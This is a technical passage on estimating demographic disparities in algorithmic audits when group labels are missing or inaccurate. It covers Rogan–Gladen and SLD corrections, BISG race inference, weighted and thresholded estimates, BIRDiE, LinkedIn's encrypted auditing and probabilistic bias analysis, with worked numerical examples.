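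| Method | Adult, shares changed | COMPAS, shares changed | CreditCard, shares changed | Adult, same shares | COMPAS, same shares | CreditCard, same shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count predicted members | 38.2 | 54.1 | 34.5 | 12.0 | 35.3 | 17.7 |
| Add up predicted probabilities | 29.9 | 33.7 | 32.5 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Count, then correct (Rogan–Gladen) | 10.3 | 49.5 | 34.1 | 8.3 | 38.1 | 33.7 |
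| Add up probabilities, then correct | 6.1 | 25.2 | 25.9 | 5.5 | 26.5 | 29.9 |
| SLD | 5.5 | 16.9 | 19.0 | 2.5 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Reuse the auxiliary data's shares | 39.7 | 34.9 | 33.4 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

SLD, named after its inventors' initials, estimates a group's share by averaging people's predicted probabilities of belonging to it. It then adjusts each probability to fit that share and repeats the two steps until the figures stop changing.

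The Rogan–Gladen correction worked well on Adult when the shares changed, but on COMPAS and CreditCard it was hardly better than the raw count. When the shares stayed the same, it was worse than the raw count on those two datasets. Their data predict group membership poorly, so sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, and the correction magnifies any error in them. SLD was the most reliable method overall, but its average error of 17 to 19 points is too large for most audits. That error is larger than the gap in missed admissions between Black and White patients in the Boston emergency data, which was 11.2 points.

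The corrected methods still work under prior probability shift, in which the groups' shares change but the members of each group still look the same to the classifier. The classifier's sensitivity and specificity then stay the same, while its predictive values change. *Causal Judge Evaluation*, a 2025 paper on grading language models, found the same contrast by varying the share of correct answers in the validation data from 30% to 70%, when the true share was about 51%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed within 0.7 points of the true share on average, while a method that predicted correctness directly from the grader's score was off by up to 14 points. With matching validation data, the direct method needed fewer human labels.

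Prior probability shift can also affect the auxiliary data, for instance if members of one group are less willing to disclose their membership. The correction allows for this in principle. But when Fabris and colleagues skewed auxiliary sets of 1,000 people, the Rogan–Gladen error reached 53.5 points on CreditCard, compared with 17.1 for SLD. Biased training data for the audited model caused much less error, because the auxiliary and audited data still resembled each other. None of the experiments changed the characteristics of people within each group, as might happen if a company moved to a region where the same address or job indicated a different group. The correction does not account for such changes.

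Separate classifiers for accepted and rejected people were essential. When Fabris and colleagues trained one classifier for both, SLD and the corrected probabilities could be less accurate than the raw count. The audited model and the group classifier use the same information about each person, so the classifier's errors depend on the model's decision. A single pair of error rates cannot correct this kind of error, called differential error.

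The method could estimate a group's share accurately without identifying its members accurately. On the Adult dataset, the corrected probabilities gave accurate shares even where the classifier was worse than chance at identifying a person's sex. The correction estimates how many people the classifier has mislabelled, not which ones. Fabris and colleagues see this as a benefit for privacy, since a company could measure a disparity without reliably inferring any customer's group. But the company would still have a classifier that assigns a group to each customer, and it could misuse those guesses even if many were wrong.

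## Using inferred probabilities of group membership

The corrections described so far require a recorded group, even an unreliable one, but many auditors have no such record. US law generally bars lenders from collecting an applicant's race for any credit except mortgages. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) explains that lenders may ask for it to check their own compliance, but applicants need not answer. LinkedIn knows the race or ethnicity of only about 6% of its US members, who volunteered it in a survey. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company tried to adjust those answers statistically to represent all members. With this adjustment, the researchers got the direction of the disparities right, but not their size.

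An auditor without reliable race labels can infer race from names and addresses. This gives each person a probability of belonging to each racial group, and the estimated disparity depends heavily on how the auditor uses these probabilities.

### Combining surname and address

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) starts with what a surname suggests about a person's group and updates it with the person's address, using Bayes' rule:

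P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) · P(*g* | *r*) / Σ P(*r*′ | *s*) · P(*g* | *r*′)

P(*r* | *s*) is the share of people with surname *s* who belong to group *r*. P(*g* | *r*) is the share of the group's national population that lives in area *g*. This share is easy to confuse with the group's share of the area's residents. The sum runs over all groups. Practitioners usually take both figures from 2010 US census tables, which cover six groups and areas that roughly match ZIP codes.

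Here is an invented example with two groups:

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with this surname | 60% | 40% |
| Share of the group's population living in this area | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Product | 0.018% | 0.004% |
| Probability for this person | 82% | 18% |

If the same person lived in an area with 0.005% of the Black population and 0.02% of the White population, their probability of being Black would fall to 27%. An address can outweigh even a distinctive surname. In mock results from *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024), people with the surnames Johnson and Washington in a Puerto Rican ZIP code are each about 90% likely to be Hispanic.

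An extension called BIFSG also multiplies each group's product by the share of that group with the person's first name. If 0.1% of Black people and 0.4% of White people had this person's first name, the 82% in the table would fall to 53%.

Multiplying the figures in this way assumes that, within each group, surname and address are independent. But relatives often live near each other and share a surname. Badrinarayanan and colleagues give the example of Asian Americans called Kim, who are more likely to live in Los Angeles's Koreatown than Asian Americans in general. The census tables put all Asian and Pacific Islander people in one group, so BISG treats a Kim as no more likely to live in Koreatown than an Asian American with an Indian surname. It therefore tends to understate the probability that a Kim in Koreatown is Asian and overstate it for a Kim elsewhere.

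Accuracy also differs by group. In the North Carolina voter data, inference from names and ZIP codes identified 80% of Hispanic voters but only 57% of Asian voters. Researchers have also found that BISG is less accurate for younger people, and Badrinarayanan and colleagues suggest this may be because its census tables are old.

Osoba and colleagues compared three versions of the method with LinkedIn members' own answers, using a score that penalizes confident mistakes. Adding first names to BISG barely helped. Using first names and surnames without addresses slightly improved the overall score but made the estimates worse for smaller groups. The comparison covers only members who answered the survey, and they differ from those who did not.

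A method can pick the right group for most people and still give inaccurate probabilities. For example, it would pick the same group for someone whether it gave that person's most likely group a probability of 99% or 60%. An auditor who averages the probabilities needs them to be calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the people given a 30% probability of belonging to a group do belong to it.

### Likeliest group or weighted average

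The usual way to use the probabilities is to turn them into labels. The auditor assigns each person to a group if its probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50% or 80%, and drops anyone for whom no group passes it. Alternatively, the auditor can count each person partly in every group. The weighted estimate of a group's average outcome is:

Σ P(*i* in group) · *Y*(*i*) / Σ P(*i* in group)

*Y*(*i*) is the outcome for person *i*, for example 1 if a lender approved the loan and 0 if not. Someone with an 82% probability of being Black counts as 0.82 of a person in the Black average and 0.18 in the White average.

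Chen and colleagues compare the methods in a town with two neighbourhoods of 100 loan applicants each. In the richer one, 70 applicants belong to group A and 30 to group B. In the poorer one, the numbers are reversed. The auditor knows only where people live, so an auditor who assigns each applicant to the more likely group labels everyone in the richer neighbourhood A and everyone in the poorer one B. The table gives A's approval rate minus B's, in percentage points. The top two cases come from Chen and colleagues, and the other two change only the approval rates.

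| Richer area, approval of A and B | Poorer area, approval of A and B | True disparity | Likeliest group | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 70% and 80% | 20% and 30% | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| 80% and 70% | 30% and 20% | 30 | 54 | 21.6 |
| 60% and 40% | 60% and 40% | 20 | 8 | 3.2 |

When the lender treats neighbours alike, the whole disparity comes from where people live, and the weighted estimate is exact. Assigning each applicant to their most likely group exaggerates the disparity because it counts B's 30 successful applicants as members of A and A's 30 rejected applicants as members of B. Majority-group labels exaggerated the gap in the same way in the invented insurance example, where weighting would have given the correct $3.60.

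The weighted estimate goes wrong when people with the same surname and address have different outcomes depending on their group. Chen and colleagues prove that, in a large sample, the error in the weighted average for group *u* is:

− E[Cov(1(*A* = *u*), *Y* | *Z*)] / P(*A* = *u*)

Here *A* is the person's true group, 1(*A* = *u*) equals 1 for members of *u* and 0 for everyone else, and *Z* is the information used to infer the group, such as surname and address. The covariance measures how much membership in *u* and the outcome vary together among people with the same *Z*. The formula averages this covariance over everyone and divides by the group's share of the population.

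With two groups, the error in the disparity simplifies to:

− E[*p*(1 − *p*) · *d*] / (P(A) · P(B))

Here *p* is the probability of belonging to A given the surname and address, and *d* is A's average outcome minus B's among people with the same surname and address. In the last case in the table, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.21 in both neighbourhoods, *d* is 0.20, and each group is half the population. The error is −0.21 × 0.20 / 0.25, or −16.8 points, so a true disparity of 20 points appears as 3.2 points.

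That case matters most for an audit of discrimination, because the lender rejects members of B more often than neighbours in the same position. The weighted estimate misses nearly all of this disparity. Assigning each person to their most likely group also understates it, but by less. The true disparity need not lie between the two estimates. Both are too low in this case, and both are too high when the lender favours B within each neighbourhood.

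Better inference reduces the error, since *p*(1 − *p*) approaches zero as the probabilities approach 0 or 1. The error can be severe for groups that BISG identifies badly. For example, if nobody's probability of being Native American exceeds 30%, people who are not Native American contribute at least 70% of the weight in the Native American average.

The error also disappears if the surname, address and any other information in *Z* fully determine the outcome. As Chen and colleagues point out, this happens when the outcome is a model's decision and *Z* includes all of the model's inputs. The auditor could then measure a disparity in selection rates without bias. But census tables link race only to names and places, so to infer race from a model's other inputs, the auditor would need separate data in which people's race is known.

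All these results assume that the probabilities are correct for the people in the audit. Census tables describe the whole population, whereas a false negative rate is calculated only from people who have the outcome. Suppose BISG gives patients with a certain surname and address a 30% probability of belonging to B, and members of B are twice as likely to have the disease as others with the same surname and address. Among those patients who have the disease, the correct probability of belonging to B is 46%. Weighting them by 30% would give them too little influence on B's estimated false negative rate.

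### The mortgage test

Mortgage lenders must report applicants' race, so Chen and colleagues could check both methods against the reported data. They used about 17 million US applications from 2011 and 2012. The public file has no surnames, so they inferred race from the census tract (a small statistical area) alone. For example, they assigned every applicant in one Alabama tract an 86% probability of being White, 10% Black and 2% Hispanic.

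Assigning groups by threshold understated the approval rates of Black and Hispanic applicants but was accurate for White applicants, so it exaggerated the disparities. The exaggeration grew as the researchers raised the threshold from 50% to 80% and 90%. The method left 6.5% of applicants unclassified at the 50% threshold and 63% at the 90% threshold. Almost all the Black applicants who remained lived in heavily Black tracts, where approval rates for Black applicants were lower than elsewhere.

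A second error worked in the opposite direction. In tracts where one group predominated, lenders approved White applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, so assigning some of them to the wrong group reduced the estimated disparity. At a threshold of 50%, the two errors partly cancelled out. Chen and colleagues warn against treating the lower threshold as more accurate in general, because the errors may not offset each other in other data.

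The weighted estimates understated the disparities, as the formula predicts when White applicants do better than neighbours of other races. Adding surnames would probably reduce the understatement, because they distinguish many neighbours whom a tract-only inference treats as identical. The test shows the direction of the errors in US mortgage data, but not how large they would be under full BISG.

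### Using surname as an instrument

The weighted estimate fails when race is still related to the outcome among people with the same surname and address. In 2025, McCartan and colleagues proposed Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), which allows for this relationship. As Xin and colleagues explain, it instead assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, location and other observed characteristics. Surname then serves as an instrument, a variable related to the outcome only through the trait under study.

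The idea is easiest to see in one neighbourhood with two surnames, each belonging to half of the sick patients. In this invented example, 90% of the patients with one surname and 20% of those with the other belong to group B. A model misses 28% of the patients with the first surname and 14% of those with the other. If surname matters only through group, two equations must hold:

0.9 × *m*(B) + 0.1 × *m*(A) = 0.28

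0.2 × *m*(B) + 0.8 × *m*(A) = 0.14

The solution is a false negative rate of 30% for B and 10% for A, a disparity of 20 percentage points. The weighted estimate of the disparity from the same data is 9.9 points. BIRDiE fits a statistical model to many surnames and places at once, using BISG's probabilities as inputs, but it relies on the same kind of comparison.

The assumption is doubtful when a broad group contains people with very different circumstances. The surnames Kim, Nguyen and Patel all suggest that someone is Asian, but they also suggest different national origins, and incomes, languages and health can differ between those communities. BIRDiE would attribute such differences to race. The assumption also fails when a decision-maker responds to the name itself. A recruiter who rejects applicants with Spanish surnames may reject a Hispanic applicant called García but not one called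 Miller from the same street. A hiring model that takes names as input could do the same.

Even a small direct effect of surname can distort the estimated disparity. Suppose the model in the example misses an extra 5% of patients with the first surname, whatever their group. The equations then give a disparity of 27.1 points, but the true disparity is 23.5. The distortion is larger when surname is a weaker predictor of group. If 50% of patients with the first surname and 30% of those with the other belonged to B, the same extra 5% would produce an estimate of 45 points when the true disparity was 21.

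The assumption is more plausible for a model that never receives names and for groups without large internal differences. Adding characteristics such as income or language can also help. An auditor with some self-reported answers can test the assumption by comparing outcomes across surnames within one group and area. Without those answers, the auditor can check whether the same pair of group rates fits many surnames. A poor fit would show that something is wrong, but a surname effect that correlates with race could still produce a good fit. Errors in the BISG probabilities also carry over into BIRDiE's estimates, including errors from assuming that surname and address are independent within each group.

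### LinkedIn's system

LinkedIn uses the weighted estimate to audit its AI systems. Osoba and colleagues describe a procedure that keeps race probabilities separate from the results of the AI system being audited. One team calculates the BISG probabilities from 2010 census tables and includes survey answers from members who gave them. The product team holds the AI system's scores and outcomes. Software matches the two encrypted files, multiplies each member's encrypted result by that member's probabilities, and adds up the products. Only the group averages are decrypted. The weighted estimate suits this procedure because it consists of sums, which some kinds of encryption let a computer calculate without reading the individual values.

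To protect members' privacy, LinkedIn's software changes each survey answer to another group with a probability of 5.3%, so nobody can be sure what a member said. Because this error is random and LinkedIn sets its rate, it is nondifferential and of known size, which makes it the easiest kind to correct. The software also lowers probabilities above 82.5% by small random amounts, so members who answered the survey do not stand out.

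The researchers checked the encrypted arithmetic on 40,000 synthetic searches with known answers, and the results matched to within 0.0003. But they made race probabilities independent of outcomes in this data, so the check shows that the software computes the weighted estimate correctly, not that the estimate is close to the true disparity.

Osoba and colleagues report two audits of live systems. The first audit, of a system that ranks members, combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group. It tested whether a lower-ranked member of one group tended to be more relevant than the member of the other group ranked just above, and found no significant sign of this in the top six positions. The second audit compared the quality of recommendations for six racial and ethnic groups, and the groups' confidence intervals all overlapped.

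LinkedIn classed both results as low bias, but its test can easily miss a disparity because two estimates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. For two independent estimates with equal standard errors, the difference must be about 41% larger for the 95% intervals to separate than for the difference to be significant in a direct test. The intervals also reflect only sampling variation. Osoba and colleagues leave accounting for uncertainty in the BISG probabilities to future work, because it would require knowing how BISG's errors are related across members. They acknowledge that members whose probabilities do not clearly favor one group pull the measured disparities toward zero.

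A separate comparison gives limited reassurance about the system's estimates. From a random sample of US members, the system estimated that 23.3% of White and 21.9% of Black members held senior roles, a gap of 1.4 points. An internal analysis of survey answers alone gave 34.6% and 33.4%, a gap of 1.2 points. The survey's seniority rates are more than 11 points higher because it reached a different set of people, so the similar gaps do not show that either gap is correct.

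### If the census stops asking about race

BISG relies on census answers for both of its tables. On 10 September 2026, the US Census Bureau published a proposed rule, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), that would restrict demographic questions on the census. The Bureau argues that the census "should be colorblind". The rule would bar questions about race and ethnicity from the 2030 census onward, according to *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (Grossi, 2026). Public comment closed on 2 November with 149,928 submissions, according to Hands Off Our Census (2026), a group of organizations that publishes analyses of the proposal. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November. The Bureau must send Congress the census topics by April 2027 and the exact questions by April 2028.

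If the rule takes effect, the existing tables will remain usable but will become outdated. This already happens quickly. The share of Americans who reported two or more races rose from 2.9% in 2010 to 10.2% in 2020, partly because the Bureau improved its questions and coding (Contreras, 2026, *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*). Probabilities from 2010 tables therefore reflect a time when far fewer people reported more than one race. The tables also lack the Middle Eastern or North African category that the government added in 2024, which the 2030 census would have been the first to include.

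The Bureau could still ask about race in the American Community Survey, a yearly sample of households. The survey could replace some of the address table, but its figures are less precise for small groups in single ZIP codes, and it includes too few people with rare surnames to rebuild the surname table well. It also depends on the census, since statisticians use census counts to make survey samples representative. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families warns in *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) that separate limits on the Bureau's privacy methods could reduce how much of the survey it publishes.

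The Bureau could instead take race from government records. Contreras reports that the Bureau already combines such records to determine people's race when it works with administrative data, but that the proposal does not say whether the records would replace people's own answers in 2030. If they did, the tables behind BISG would include the recording errors that linked health records reveal, and auditors would have no census answers to measure those errors against.

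## Ranges and bounds when the error rates are uncertain

An auditor who has only a rough idea of how often a group label is wrong, perhaps from a study at another hospital, can report a range of disparities instead of a single figure. In a bias analysis, the range follows from assumptions about the size of the errors. Other methods make few such assumptions and find every disparity consistent with the data.

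Medical researchers seldom investigate measurement error or correct for it. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* (Gerlach-Wood, Tilling and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 565 medical studies. Of these, 44% mentioned measurement error, and only 7% of those that mentioned it investigated it or corrected for it.

### Drawing the error rates at random

The simplest bias analysis repeats the correction for several fixed error rates, but it doesn't show which results are more likely. In a probabilistic bias analysis, the auditor assigns each error rate a probability distribution and draws from it thousands of times.

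Take the earlier example of 10,000 sick patients. The model missed 1,200, of whom the records list 228 in group B, and found 8,800, of whom the records list 652 in B. The auditor believes that the label's sensitivity is about 0.70, and very probably between 0.60 and 0.80. The best guess for specificity is 0.98, with a range of 0.97 to 0.99. The analysis then has six steps:

1. Choose a distribution for each error rate. Many analysts use the beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β.
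2. Draw one value from each distribution, for example a sensitivity of 0.66 and a specificity of 0.975.
3. Correct the counts with these values. Here, B has 312 missed patients and 680 found ones.
4. Recompute the disparity, which is 21.6 percentage points for this draw.
5. Add sampling error, by drawing a random number from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is the standard error of the corrected disparity (about 2 points).
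6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 thousands of times. Report the median and the range that contains the middle 95% of the results, called the simulation interval.

A Canadian study of cancer patients, *Probabilistic bias analysis for exposure misclassification of household income by neighbourhood*, gives formulas for the first step. They turn a best guess *x* and a 95% range from *L* to *U* into a beta distribution:

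sd = (*U* − *L*) / (2 × 1.96)

α = *x* · (*x*(1 − *x*) / sd² − 1)

β = (1 − *x*) · (*x*(1 − *x*) / sd² − 1)

For the specificity, α is about 737 and β about 15. The auditor is therefore claiming to know as much as if someone had checked 752 people outside B and found 15 of them recorded as being in B. An auditor without evidence that strong should choose a wider range.

In this example, uncertainty about the error rates alone puts the disparity between about 18 and 24 points. Adding sampling error widens the interval to about 15 to 25 points. A standard confidence interval that ignores label error runs from 12 to 18 points.

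A simulation interval depends on the chosen distributions, so it doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of containing the true disparity. Gerlach-Wood and colleagues contrast it with the interval from a full Bayesian analysis, which does have that chance if the model and the starting distributions are right. The Bayesian analysis also uses the audited data to update the distributions. According to *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States*, the two approaches give nearly identical results when the data contain little information about the error rates.

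The shape of the distribution assumed for the error rates can matter as much as its range. *Effect of alcohol consumption on breast cancer* reports an odds ratio of 1.05 before correction. Under nondifferential error, the corrected odds ratio was 1.82 with beta distributions (simulation interval 1.20 to 3.38) and 2.29 with logit-logistic distributions (1.23 to 11.84).

### Correlated draws

An auditor who suspects differential error can draw separate error rates for missed and found patients, which widens the range considerably. If sensitivity is the same for both groups, raising it from 0.60 to 0.80 only lowers the corrected disparity from 20.4 to 19.7 points. If sensitivity is 0.60 for missed patients and 0.80 for found ones, the disparity is 27.2 points, and with the two values swapped it is 13.6.

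Independent draws often make the records much more accurate for missed patients than for found ones, or the reverse, which may be unrealistic. The same clerks fill in the same form for all patients, so records that are accurate for one group are probably accurate for the other, and the analyst can correlate the two draws to reflect this. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for the example, including sampling error.

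| Assumption about the error rates | Interval for the disparity |
|---|---|
| Known exactly | 16 to 24 points |
| Uncertain, but the same for missed and found patients | 15 to 25 points |
| Drawn separately, with a correlation of 0.8 | 15 to 26 points |
| Drawn separately and independently | 13 to 28 points |

The auditor also has to assume a value for the correlation, because it can't be estimated from the audited data. A high value keeps the error rates for missed and found patients close together, which partly rules out the differential error that the auditor wanted to allow for.

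### Impossible draws

Some draws produce negative counts. In the example, this happens when the specificity is below about 0.926. The R package episensr discards every draw that gives a count of zero or less.

Discarding impossible draws changes the distribution the auditor chose. Suppose the auditor in the example considers every specificity from 0.90 to 0.99 equally likely. About 29% of the draws are impossible, and many of the rest are barely possible because they imply that B has almost no found patients. Before adding sampling error, the median disparity is 29 points and the interval runs from 18 to 81. The upper end comes from draws that would be impossible if specificity were slightly lower.

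The auditor should therefore report how many draws they kept. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, an evaluation of software that reads head scans, applies the same method to errors in the radiologists' diagnoses. The researchers made 50,000 draws, discarded the impossible ones and treated the share they kept as evidence of whether their assumptions fitted the data. If most draws are impossible, the auditor should reconsider the distributions they drew from.

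### Correcting individual records

The steps above use only a table of counts. An auditor who wants to adjust for age or hospital, or to use survey weights, needs a record-level analysis. After each draw of sensitivity and specificity, the auditor converts them into predictive values for each outcome. These values serve as the probabilities for assigning each person to a group at random, as in multiple imputation. The auditor then fits the regression to the reassigned data, adds sampling error and repeats the process with a new draw.

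*Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* (Ghoreishi, Kurth and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result depends on assuming nondifferential error. The researchers used a US health survey of 11,180 adults, 2.2% of whom called themselves vegetarian. The survey also asked people to list everything they had eaten on up to two days, and 68% of the self-described vegetarians had eaten meat, poultry or fish. Measured against these lists, the label had a sensitivity of 32% and a specificity of 98%. The researchers made 100,000 draws for each analysis of low bone density.

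| Analysis | Odds ratio for low bone density | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Self-described vegetarians | 1.11 | 0.76 to 1.63 |
| Vegetarians according to the food lists | 1.27 | 0.80 to 2.01 |
| Corrected, nondifferential error | 2.16 | 1.06 to 4.94 |
| Corrected, differential error | 1.33 | 0.45 to 3.54 |
| Corrected with predictive values, differential error | 1.33 | 0.64 to 2.65 |

When the researchers assumed nondifferential error, the odds ratio doubled and its interval excluded 1, a result the food lists do not support. When they allowed the error rates to differ by outcome, the estimate was close to the reference result, but the interval was much wider. Two days of meals are an imperfect reference, since a meat-eater can go two days without meat, but the comparison needs only a common standard.

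Ghoreishi and colleagues drew predictive values directly, which gave a narrower interval and avoided negative counts. They could do this because they had food lists for everyone in the study.

Gerlach-Wood and colleagues found 17 public tools for this kind of analysis, but few options for labels with more than two categories, such as race. The code in *SAS and R code for probabilistic quantitative bias analysis*, by Fox, Maclehose and Lash, is for two-category variables. An auditor can compare one pair of groups at a time, but this ignores people recorded in a third group.

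### COVID-19 in an urban county

Bias analysis can also correct inferred labels. *Estimating the Unknown* (2021) examines COVID-19 cases in Fulton County, Georgia, from February to August 2020. Race or ethnicity was missing for 36% of the cases, according to a summary by the University of Washington's Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness. The researchers inferred it with BISG.

The researchers then tested the inferred labels on cases whose race was on file. Of the people BISG labelled Black, 93% were recorded as Black, but only 55% of those it labelled White were recorded as White. Using the inferred labels without correction would have counted too many cases as White. They therefore drew predictive values from distributions based on this test and reassigned the cases with missing race 100,000 times.

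The corrected difference in infection rates between Black and White residents was 1.3 times as large as the difference among cases with recorded race, and the difference between Hispanic and White residents was 1.6 times as large. Much of this growth is arithmetic, because including the cases with missing race multiplied every group's rate by 1.5 to 1.8. The rate rose 1.5-fold for Black residents and 1.7-fold for White residents, so the disparity between them widened when measured as a difference but narrowed when measured as a ratio, which fell by roughly a tenth.

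The correction also assumes that BISG was as accurate for cases with missing race as for cases where race was recorded. Race was seldom missing for hospital patients, so the two sets of cases differed in severity. BISG's predictive values also shifted during the pandemic, probably because the mix of infected people changed.

### COVID-19 deaths among California workers

*Demographic changes in COVID-19 mortality during the pandemic* (Gebreegziabher, Bui and colleagues, 2024) covers 26,068 deaths among Californian workers aged 18 to 64. Race came from death certificates for the dead and from a household survey for the working population. Death certificates often list Native people as another race, so the researchers ran a bias analysis with 10,000 simulations.

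They assumed that death certificates correctly identified between 55% and 85% of American Indian workers, and between 85% and 95% of Asian, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander workers. They treated every value within a range as equally likely. The table gives the odds of death relative to White workers, with simulation intervals in parentheses.

| Period | American Indian, original | American Indian, corrected | Asian and Pacific Islander, original | Asian and Pacific Islander, corrected |
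|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to June 2020 | 2.4 | 5.3 (3.2 to 20.4) | 1.9 | 2.3 (2.1 to 2.5) |
| July to November 2020 | 2.7 | 6.4 (3.6 to 94.7) | 1.6 | 1.9 (1.8 to 2.1) |
| December 2020 to May 2021 | 3.5 | 7.7 (4.6 to 22.1) | 1.6 | 1.9 (1.7 to 2.0) |
| June 2021 to January 2022 | 3.9 | 9.3 (5.2 to 42.6) | 0.63 | 0.71 (0.67 to 0.76) |
| February to May 2022 | 3.0 | 6.2 (3.9 to 13.4) | 0.55 | 0.62 (0.58 to 0.66) |

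The Asian and Pacific Islander columns show the effect of differential error. When death certificates miss some of a group's deaths, its risk looks too low, whether the true risk is above or below that of White workers. The correction therefore raised the ratios, moving the early ones, which were above 1, further from 1 and the later ones, which were below 1, closer to it.

The American Indian ratios more than doubled, which is more than errors in the death certificates can explain. If certificates identify 70% of American Indian deaths, correcting for this raises the ratio by a factor of only about 1.4. The researchers meant to study errors in death records, but they also let the survey's specificity vary between 99% and 100%. Even this narrow range can have a large effect, because the survey counted only 117,661 American Indian workers compared with more than 9 million White ones. At a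 specificity of 99%, more than three-quarters of the recorded American Indian workers would be White.

In the published totals for all five periods, the odds ratio from the original labels is 3.0. At the midpoint of each assumed range, it rises to 3.9 if only the death certificates contain errors and to 6.3 if the survey does too. Most of the correction comes from assumed errors in the survey, which the researchers treated as the standard. The finding that American Indian workers had a higher risk in every period holds with or without the correction, but how much higher depends on the assumed error rates.

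For the Asian and Pacific Islander group in the first period, the original confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.3, wider than the corrected one. The simulation seems to have left out sampling error, so the corrected intervals reflect only uncertainty about the labels.

### Errors in group probabilities

Probabilities from BISG need a different bias analysis, because no one has a recorded group that is simply right or wrong. Wastvedt and colleagues developed one for audits of medical models. They extend the earlier formula for the false negative rate to other measures:

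rate(*a*) = E[*I* · *h*₁ · *h*₂] / E[*I* · *h*₁]

E is the average over everyone, and *I* again marks the members of group *a*. *h*₁ is 1 for people in the denominator, and *h*₂ is 1 for those who also count in the numerator. For the false negative rate, *h*₁ is 1 for patients with the disease, and *h*₂ is 1 for those the model did not flag. For the positive predictive value, *h*₁ is 1 for flagged patients, and *h*₂ is 1 for those with the disease.

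The weighted estimate replaces *I* with each person's probability of belonging to the group. Its error depends on two sensitivity parameters:

- ε is the average probability minus the true share of members, among people in the numerator.
- ε′ is the same difference among people who are in the denominator but not the numerator.

Let *W* be the weighted estimate for the group, *R* the rate for all groups together, and *q* the group's true share of the denominator. In a large sample, the error is:

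*W* − true rate = [(1 − *W*) · *R* · ε − *W* · (1 − *R*) · ε′] / *q*

Among the 10,000 sick patients, *R* is 12% and *q* is 10%. Suppose BISG gives missed patients an average probability of 20% of belonging to B, when 25% of them do, and gives found patients an average of 8.6%, when 8.0% of them do. Then ε is −0.05, ε′ is about 0.007, and the weighted estimate *W* is 24%. The formula gives an error of −6 points, and subtracting it from *W* gives the true false negative rate of 30%. Wastvedt and colleagues write that they add the error, which would give 18% here and double the mistake.

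An auditor doesn't know ε and ε′ and has to try a range of values for each. Some values can be ruled out because they would put the true share below 0 or above 1. The error is largest in one direction when ε is at its lowest and ε′ at its highest, and largest in the other direction when ε is at its highest and ε′ at its lowest, so the auditor needs to calculate only those two combinations. Repeating the calculation on resampled data accounts for sampling error. The auditor also needs an estimate of the group's share of the denominator, from a source such as published disease rates.

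Wastvedt and colleagues also offer a simpler bound on the error, which needs only the group's estimated and true shares of the denominator. It assumes that the error in the probabilities is no larger in the numerator than in the whole denominator, which is guaranteed if ε and ε′ have the same sign. In the example above, the probabilities add up to exactly 1,000 members of B, so the bound would be zero even though the error is 6 points. The signs are opposite whenever the probabilities are right on average for the sick patients but wrong for missed and found patients separately. The bound is therefore unsafe when race may be related to the model's mistakes among people with the same name and address.

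### The osteoporosis audit

The researchers tried their method on a model that predicts osteoporosis. They trained the model on older women's Medicare claims and tested it on 100,000 records. They used probabilities from BISG and from a version that includes first names. The audit covered White, Black, Hispanic and American Indian or Alaska Native women, because the other two groups lacked reliable osteoporosis rates.

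One study assumed several levels of error in the probabilities of group membership. The lowest levels matched the average errors of the two inference methods in health insurance data, and the others were 5%, 10% and 20% of each group's true share. The study also compared errors unrelated to the model's mistakes with errors perfectly correlated with those mistakes.

Some differences in false positive rates remained even at high levels of error when the errors were unrelated. With correlated errors of 20%, the ranges for all four groups overlapped, so the auditor could no longer tell which groups had higher rates. At the error level found for the version with first names, the ranges were narrow under both assumptions.

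Wastvedt and colleagues consider the unrelated case more likely because they see no reason why osteoporosis should be linked to having a name that is unusual for one's group. But a link between osteoporosis and race is enough to cause error, because BISG then understates some groups' share of the patients. They used separate osteoporosis rates for each race elsewhere in the same analysis. BISG's small average error in a whole population is therefore weak evidence that ε and ε′ are small among patients.

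In simulations with samples of 1,000 to 10,000 people, sampling error usually exceeded the error from the inferred race probabilities, except when race was strongly related to the outcome after accounting for those probabilities. Wastvedt and colleagues expect sampling error to exceed this bias in small groups, some of which make up less than 1% of a sample. Their simulated groups were each about half of the population, so they did not test this directly. BISG is also least accurate for the smallest groups. For a company with millions of customers, errors in the probabilities can easily matter more than sampling error.

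### Every disparity the data allow

An auditor may prefer not to guess the size of the errors. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, show how to find every disparity compatible with the available data, which statisticians call partial identification. The auditor has one dataset with outcomes, surnames and addresses, and another that links surnames and addresses to race, but none that contains both race and outcomes.

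Return to the town with two neighbourhoods of 100 loan applicants each. In the richer one, 70 applicants belong to group A and the lender approved 54 applicants. If as many approvals as possible went to A, all 54 did. If as few as possible did, the 30 members of B received 30 approvals and A received the other 24. In general, if a share *p* of people with the same surname and address belong to A and the lender approved a share *q*, the share who are both in A and approved lies between:

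max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) and min(*p*, *q*)

The lender approved 46 applicants in the poorer neighbourhood, where 30 applicants belong to A, so A received between 0 and 30 of those approvals. Across the town, A received between 24 and 84 of the 100 approvals. Since each group has 100 applicants, A's approval rate minus B's is between −52 and 68 percentage points. The true disparity is 20 points and the weighted estimate is 3.2, but the data fit every value in the range equally well.

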